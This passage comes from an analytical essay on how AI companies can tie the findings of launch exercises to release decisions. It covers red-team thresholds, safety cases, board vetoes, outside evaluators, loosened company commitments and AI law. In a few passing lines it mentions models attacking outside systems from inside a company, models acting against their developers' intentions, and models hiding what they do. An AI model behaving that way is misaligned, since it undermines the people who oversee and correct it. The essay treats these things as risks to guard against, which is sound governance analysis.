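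| | Plan before | Plan after | Who and by when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access on 15 June | Everyone | Vetted customers only | Head of product rewrites the invitations by 7 May |
| General access | 15 June | 27 July at the earliest | Chief executive decides again in July |
| Red-team test | 40 attempts | 400 attempts; more than 20 successes keep access restricted | Red-team leader, by 11 June |
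| Nights and weekends | Nobody on shift | Two people on every shift, able to cut off an account within 30 minutes | Head of security, by 12 June |
| Suspending a large customer | Sales director only | Any analyst on shift | Sales director, by 14 May |

The board member and the researcher preferred the full delay. The chief executive wrote that vetting would keep out most of the customers she was worried about, and that she would reconsider if the longer red-team test went badly. She could be wrong, but Calder keeps its conference announcement. It has also found problems with the rota and the suspension rule that it would want to fix whichever option it chose.

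### How exercises fail

The best-known rigged exercise is Millennium Challenge 2002, a war game that cost about $250 million and involved some 13,500 people. The US military used it to test new ideas about fast, networked warfare against an invented state in the Persian Gulf. The general in charge had told reporters that the enemy side was free to win. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who commanded that side, sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans couldn't intercept them, then struck first with missiles and small boats. In the simulation he sank at least 16 ships, including an aircraft carrier.

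The controllers refloated the fleet and carried on. Later they made Van Riper put his air-defence equipment where the Americans could destroy it, and forbade him to fire on aircraft bringing in troops. He stepped down as enemy commander partway through. Officials denied rigging the game, but according to Micah Zenko's *Red Team* (2015), the military admitted in its final report that "the end state was scripted".

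Refloating the ships was defensible, because thousands of real troops were waiting to train in the later stages. The mistake was to restrict the enemy afterwards and then present the American victory as support for the new ideas. The equivalent in an AI company would probably be less obvious. Somebody says "let's assume the filter would have caught that", the facilitator agrees, and the launch plan stays as it was. The facilitator should write down beforehand which events he may undo, and log each time he overrules a player, because the result is worth little if all of those rulings help the plan.

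If the decision owner sends a deputy, the exercise can't show what she would do. One sign of this problem is a player who keeps saying "I'd have to check with her". The session can still be useful, for example by revealing an empty rota. If she cancels on the day, the facilitator should offer her a 90-minute version later that week, with one inject and the question about the release date, before agreeing to go ahead without her.

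A company should also be suspicious if its plans survive every scenario. Suppose each exercise has a 20% chance of exposing a weakness serious enough to change the plan. Ten exercises in a row with no change would then happen only about 11% of the time. The plans may be that good, but more likely the scenarios are too gentle or the players explain the problems away. To check, the facilitator can make the scenario harder until the plan fails. Calder's players could start with an alert that somebody reads after ten minutes, then try an hour, six hours and a day. Once they find the delay that makes the plan fail, they can discuss how likely that delay is instead of whether the plan works.

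The most common failure may be that nobody records a decision. The notes list "themes" and "learnings", and a week later the head of product thinks everyone supported the launch, while the analyst thinks they agreed to wait. To prevent this, Calder sets aside the last half-hour of the exercise for recording a decision. The decision can be "no change", as long as the chief executive writes it down with her reasons.

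Lawyers may object that written doubts could be used as evidence in a lawsuit after an accident. This concern is reasonable, so it is sensible to ask them beforehand how to keep the record. But without a record, a company will struggle to show that it took a warning seriously, and the next team to run an exercise will have nothing to learn from.

### Measuring what the exercise changed

Players' praise is poor evidence that an exercise changed anything, so the company should compare their estimates and preferred options from before and after it. The company also needs a comparison group that only reads a briefing, because the facts alone may change people's minds.

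Calder could choose sixteen managers and engineers who know the launch plan and draw lots. Eight of them sit in on the exercise and write the same private answers as the players. The other eight spend an hour with a document that includes the facts from all three injects. If the document left those out, the comparison would mix up the effect of the exercise with the effect of learning about the rota. Suppose the results look like this:

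| | Exercise group: before | Exercise group: after | Briefing group: before | Briefing group: after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median estimate of the risk | 3% | 7% | 3% | 5% |
| Prefer a general launch | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The median estimate rose by four percentage points in the exercise group and by two in the group that had only the briefing, so the exercise added about two. Four people in the exercise group gave up on a general launch, compared with one in the briefing group.

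These groups are too small to settle much. If the exercise had no effect on people's preferences, chance alone would still produce a gap this large in the same direction about 16% of the time. If Calder repeated the comparison at its next two launches with different staff and got the same results, that figure would fall to about 1%. The chief executive can't be included in the random draw because she has to take part in the exercise. Her answers before and after are worth keeping, but nobody can say what she would have decided after reading the briefing.

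Some shifts have nothing to do with what people learned. A morning of imagined disasters might make everyone more pessimistic in general. To check for this, the questionnaire can include an unrelated risk, such as a power failure that takes the service offline for a day. If estimates of that risk also rise, part of the change is due to mood. Players may also write what they think the facilitator wants to hear, so they should send their answers anonymously to someone outside the company. A third round of questions in the week of the sign-off meeting would show whether the effect had faded.

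A change in opinion also needn't be an improvement. Serious attacks are too rare for Calder to find out soon whether 7% was a better estimate than 5%, but it can ask both groups for forecasts that can be checked within weeks, such as how many of the red team's 400 attempts will succeed, or how long the new weekend shift will take to cut off an account in an unannounced drill. If the exercise group guesses 50 minutes, the briefing group guesses 15 and the drill takes 45, the exercise group has probably learned something about its own company from the exercise. If the briefing group's guesses are regularly closer, Calder should send the chief executive the document instead of having her spend a morning on the exercise.

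## Tying the result to the release decision

Calder's chief executive left the exercise with five written changes, but she could still drop any of them the following week. Governments have this problem too. Two American exercises exposed serious weaknesses before a real disaster, but officials fixed few of them.

### Hurricane Pam and Crimson Contagion

In July 2004, about 300 officials spent five days in Baton Rouge working through a fictional storm called Hurricane Pam. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid for the exercise. In the scenario, a slow hurricane pushed water over the levees of New Orleans, flooded most of the city and killed around 60,000 people. The planners assumed that more than 100,000 residents would have no way to leave. Participants drafted plans for rescue, shelter and medical care, and a contractor had combined them into one document by January 2005.

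No single body had the job of finishing that plan. FEMA controlled the money for follow-up workshops, and a Senate committee later heard that the agency had postponed one because it couldn't find about $15,000 for travel. Louisiana's emergency plan of April 2005 made the state transport department responsible for evacuation transport, but the department's secretary told the Senate inquiry that it had made no plans to provide any. Hurricane Katrina struck on 29 August 2005, thirteen months after the exercise, and killed well over a thousand people. Rescuers did follow one scheme from the exercise, taking people from rooftops to dry ground where buses would collect them, but many then waited days for a bus.

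The US Department of Health and Human Services ran the Crimson Contagion exercise from January to August 2019 with twelve states and many federal agencies. In the scenario, tourists brought a new strain of flu back from China, and it killed 586,000 Americans. According to the department's draft report of October 2019, officials disagreed about which agency was in charge, states didn't know how to request supplies, and the country couldn't make enough masks or ventilators.

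The department was responsible for the report but had authority over few of the remedies. Congress controlled the emergency money, the White House decided which agency led, and private firms made the masks. The president did sign an order on flu vaccine production that September. COVID-19 reached the United States in January 2020, and the White House changed the lead agency in March.

Crimson Contagion is weak evidence of neglect because five months was too short to build mask factories, although officials could have used that time to settle who was in charge. Inquiries also focus on exercises that were followed by a disaster, so nobody knows how often officials ignore findings and no harm results. In both cases, though, the people who wrote the findings lacked the money or the authority to act on them. An AI company has an advantage because its chief executive controls the launch date, the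 staff rota and the budget. But she may be the person most committed to the launch, so the company needs to make it harder for her to go back on what she wrote.

### Tripwires

A tripwire lets people argue about the limit before anyone knows the result. Calder's rule that more than 20 successful attacks in 400 attempts will keep access restricted has a trigger and an action. It doesn't say who restricts access, or what happens if the test runs late. A fuller version might read:

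> If the red team produces a working attack in 13 or more of 400 attempts on the release version, or has not finished by 11 June, only vetted customers get access on 15 June. The head of product closes general sign-up by noon on 12 June. Only the chief executive can change this rule. She must do so in writing and tell the board before access widens.

The limit has dropped from 20 to 13 because this version changes who has to prove what. Suppose Calder wants to restrict access if more than one attempt in twenty would succeed in the long run. Under a "danger shown" rule, it restricts access only if the test gives strong evidence that the true rate is above that limit. Under a "danger not ruled out" rule, it restricts access unless the test gives strong evidence that the true rate is below it. If strong evidence means a result at least as extreme as one that a model exactly at the limit would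 give less than 5% of the time, the two rules work like this:

| Successes in 400 attempts | "Danger shown" | "Danger not ruled out" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 or fewer | General access | General access |
| 13 to 27 | General access | Vetted customers only |
| 28 or more | Vetted customers only | Vetted customers only |

The two rules lead to different errors. Under "danger shown", a model with a true success rate of 7%, which is over the limit, would get general access about 47% of the time. Under "danger not ruled out", that would almost never happen, but a model with an acceptable true rate of 3% would face restrictions about 42% of the time.

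The wording of the release rule also affects how much testing people want. Forty attempts with no successes can't rule the danger out, because a model at the limit would produce that result 13% of the time. A team that wants to launch therefore benefits from a small test if the rule blocks release only when danger is shown, and from a large one if the rule blocks release until danger is ruled out.

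OpenAI applied the stricter standard to Astra in August 2026, as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4. Other companies have chosen weaker wording. In the policies METR quotes, Amazon applies safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold, and xAI describes thresholds it "may utilize". METR also found that eight of the twelve policies in force in December 2025 set conditions for halting development, as distinct from release.

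A tripwire is weak because the executive who set it can usually remove it. Mengesha (2026) explains in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies resist written triggers because vague rules preserve managers' freedom under competitive pressure and their bargaining power with regulators and rivals. A badly set trigger can also raise repeated false alarms, which create pressure to relax it.

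Mengesha's remedy is a public registry where AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file dated if-then plans for a shared set of scenarios. They might also post bonds, which they would lose if a trigger occurred and they failed to act. The bonds would have to be large, because losing $10 million wouldn't change Calder's decision if a delay would cost it $300 million. Someone would also have to rule on whether the trigger had occurred, and a company with that much at stake would dispute the ruling.

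### Safety cases

A tripwire stops a release when a particular result comes in. Under a safety case, the release waits until somebody has made a convincing argument that it is safe. Missing evidence then counts against the release, and the people who want to go ahead have to find that evidence.

OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models when it proposed something similar for training in September 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions. OpenAI concedes that a safety case for an AI model can't yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because each new level of capability brings behaviour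 that nobody has studied.

A safety case also needs an independent judge. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The regulator must accept an operator's case before the operator can run an installation. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the company would write the cases about its own training runs and could change the guidelines at any time.

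A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, even though the Nimrod had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified when they handed the work over. An AI company could make the same mistake by treating a year of uneventful releases as proof that its safeguards work. To guard against this, it could give dissenting engineers a week to challenge the safety case before the person deciding on the release reads it, and attach their objections.

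### Conditional launch dates

A company can also make the condition part of the announcement. Calder might tell customers that general access begins on 27 July if the model passes its security tests, and put the same words in its sales contracts. Delaying the release because the model failed those tests would then not break a promise. Calder could still waive the condition, but customers who had read it might ask why. Some customers may prefer a rival that offers a firm date.

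The condition also has to be one that outsiders can check. They can't check Anthropic's condition for ending its pretraining delay, because it depends on whether Anthropic is satisfied with its own progress. The company did publish one figure. It used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. But that number doesn't show how many serious flaws remain. A stricter condition would name the kinds of flaw that must be eliminated before training begins.

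### Boards with a veto

A veto gives someone other than the decision owner the power to stop a launch. Its value depends on what happens to the people who use it. OpenAI's board had full authority over its chief executive when it dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days the company agreed to take him back. Three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. The dispute wasn't about a particular release, but directors who blocked a launch against the wishes of staff and investors could face the same threat.

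Anthropic tried to protect its directors from this kind of pressure through its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that the founders were handing control of the board to outside experts with a limited financial interest in the company's success. The trustees choose directors but don't vote on launches, so they can influence a release only slowly. Anthropic said the same year that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

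The board member in the second room might use a smaller power more often. Calder could let her postpone any launch once, by 14 days, without a majority and without proving that the model is dangerous. That is enough time to call a full board meeting or repeat a test, and she wouldn't be risking her seat for such a short delay.

### Protected dissent

One example of formal dissent comes from NASA after the Columbia accident. In June 2006, its chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still come off the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and overruled them, and Discovery flew safely in July. Griffin accepted the risk partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, which is also why the two men didn't appeal.

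The safe landing doesn't prove that Griffin was right. But unlike the officials who approved Challenger, he knew who disagreed and why, and his reasons were on record. Protected dissent can inform a leader's decision and help get the reasons for it on record, but it can't stop a leader who has listened and still wants to launch.

Companies can easily discourage dissent without meaning to ban it. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise the company, and anyone who refused risked losing their shares. OpenAI dropped these terms after journalists published them, and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares.

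California has since made some protection mandatory. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to give staff an anonymous channel for reporting catastrophic risks, update whoever made the report every month, and brief officers and directors every quarter. The monthly update may help most, because many employees stay silent when they expect a warning to change nothing. But if a launch is six weeks away, the quarterly briefing could easily come after it. The owner of the release decision should read every objection before the sign-off meeting and answer each one in writing before access opens.

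### Outside evaluators with staff-like access

An evaluator working inside the company can notice if staff drop a tripwire or shorten a test. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes would also report incidents and assess both training methods and finished models.

Anthropic began giving METR employee-level access in October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or safety practices, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR can dispute these in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

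Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest and needs approval to publish. Reuters reported, in a story carried by CNA, that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

None of these evaluators can stop a release. They can only publish what they find, and because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, they may depend on the company's goodwill for their next assignment. METR has still published some unwelcome findings. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methods behind one of Anthropic's risk reports while agreeing that the risk was low. A company could strengthen the arrangement by giving evaluators a fixed term that it can't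 cut short and requiring the decision owner to read their findings before sign-off.

### How promises loosen

Frontier developers have already loosened some of their own rules. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, lets the company weaken its safeguards after a rival's careless release. The reasoning is that holding back protects few people once criminals can get the same help elsewhere. Mengesha writes that Anthropic has a similar provision, and objects that these clauses relax commitments without improving anyone's ability to limit the harm.

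OpenAI's conditions, such as keeping its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, limit the damage but don't remove it. Suppose three companies each block 97% of dangerous requests and a fourth releases an equally capable model that blocks 50%. If the other three drop to 80%, their safeguards are still stronger than the fourth's. But if the fourth company later fixes or withdraws its model, criminals will still have three models that block only 80% of dangerous requests instead of 97%. A clause of this kind should therefore oblige a company to restore its safeguards once the reason for lowering them has gone.

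Anthropic changed a more basic promise on 24 February 2026, when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without the necessary safeguards, according to The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake*. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

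The company argues that stopping alone achieves little. Fortune (2026) reports that in June the company supported a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions. Amodei went further in November, calling a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

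Critics answer that the promise mattered most in exactly this situation. The AI Monitor compares a voluntary policy to a brake that works "only while the driver consents". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed the change among the decisions that made him ask what kind of company Anthropic was. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei replied by listing choices that had put Anthropic at a disadvantage, including the delay to Mythos, strict filters on biology and support for SB 53.

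Anthropic delayed pretraining in November although no pledge required it to, so the company was still willing to wait after withdrawing its pledge. But rivals, regulators and employees can't rely on that willingness when they make plans. Anyone who trusted the pledge when joining Anthropic in 2024 had no say in its withdrawal.

A company can help its promises last by applying any weaker rule only to models whose training starts after the change. This prevents it from loosening a threshold for a model that is about to cross it. Anthropic updated its policy about a week before launching Claude Opus 4. Under this approach, the older version would have applied to that release.

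Another answer is to have all the companies make the same commitments. OpenAI complained in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. It proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. But as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out, the essay doesn't settle where the first threshold lies, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI wants to set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text, but its chief scientist has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between labs.

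### Models that stay inside the company

Most of these devices apply to public releases, but a company can use a powerful model without releasing it. Axios reports that Anthropic's staff were using Model 2, the unreleased model from its August risk report, for coding, generating data and long autonomous tasks. Anthropic explained that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to sell. A tripwire on the launch date would never apply to a model like this, even though the model could attack outside systems from within the company, as OpenAI's models did in July, or help build a more dangerous successor.

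To address the second danger, Anthropic has introduced a 14-day wait before it uses any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days in the same essay and said the company might lengthen its own wait over time, according to The Straits Times.

Waiting 14 days would slow development only slightly. Suppose a new model makes research 50% faster than the previous one, and the next generation would take 120 days with its help. Researchers work at the old speed during the wait, so each day of waiting delays the next generation by a third of a day. A 14-day wait would delay it by less than five days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 20 to 30. The 50% figure is hypothetical, but METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help suggests that the true figure could be higher. Even if the new model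 made research twice as fast, a 14-day wait would delay the next generation by only seven days.

The rule may be more useful for giving staff time to test the model. They could use the two weeks to run the decoy tests and look for signs that the model hides what it is doing, before it writes code or data that its successor will learn from. That only works if a bad result can extend the wait. The rule also covers only one kind of internal use, though Anthropic separately held back the full internal deployment of one frontier model in November.

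The simplest fix for Calder would be to run part of its red-team test earlier. Employees could not give the model internet access or the ability to change code until it had passed, and the vetted-access rule for customers would also apply to staff.

### What the law adds

Law can make a promise harder to withdraw, but by December 2026 few laws gave anyone the power to stop a release on safety grounds.

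The European Union has the strongest rules. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on systemic risk, which the Code of Practice sets out in detail. The Commission can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company that earned Anthropic's third-quarter revenue every quarter, 3% would be about $2 billion, enough to affect whether it launches a model or delays it.

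The Act covers models kept for internal use less clearly. Its preamble generally exempts purely internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always meet the relevant obligations.

California's SB 53 holds large developers to their own promises by requiring them to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to the legal text METR quotes. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Developers must also explain how they review risks before deploying a model or using one extensively inside the company, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, far less than the cost of a delay.

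The company still decides what to promise. Calvin complains that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding provisions on internal deployment. SB 53 can hold Anthropic only to that framework.

California added two laws on outside checks in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. SB 813 creates a process for designating independent evaluators but doesn't require developers to hire them. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026).

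New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated a text closer to California's. Illinois's SB 315 takes the same transparency-based approach. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic backed the California, New York and Illinois measures.

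Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The one-page document has four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives both sets of reports. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

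A company can use the AI Responsibility Accord to bring an exercise's findings to the board, since the committee has to make sure that staff fix the problems the auditors identify. But a company that ignored the committee would break no law. Trump later created a federal "Super Intelligence Force", which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of 4 October (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026).

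OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much power a federal regulator should have. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal would make government testing compulsory for the most capable models, but the testing agency's job would be "not to approve or block deployments" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). The same month, Anthropic proposed letting an agency block or recall models that pose unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators can ground aircraft.

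Lawsuits put some pressure on companies in the meantime, because a company may have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that new legislation shouldn't weaken this liability, which he calls vital but not sufficient on its own. A recorded warning that nobody acted on could be damaging evidence in a lawsuit, so liability gives the decision owner a financial reason to answer her staff's objections.

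The American government has also shown that it can restrict access to AI models without a dedicated safety law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The department cited national security concerns but didn't define them, so the company had no published test to prepare for or pass.
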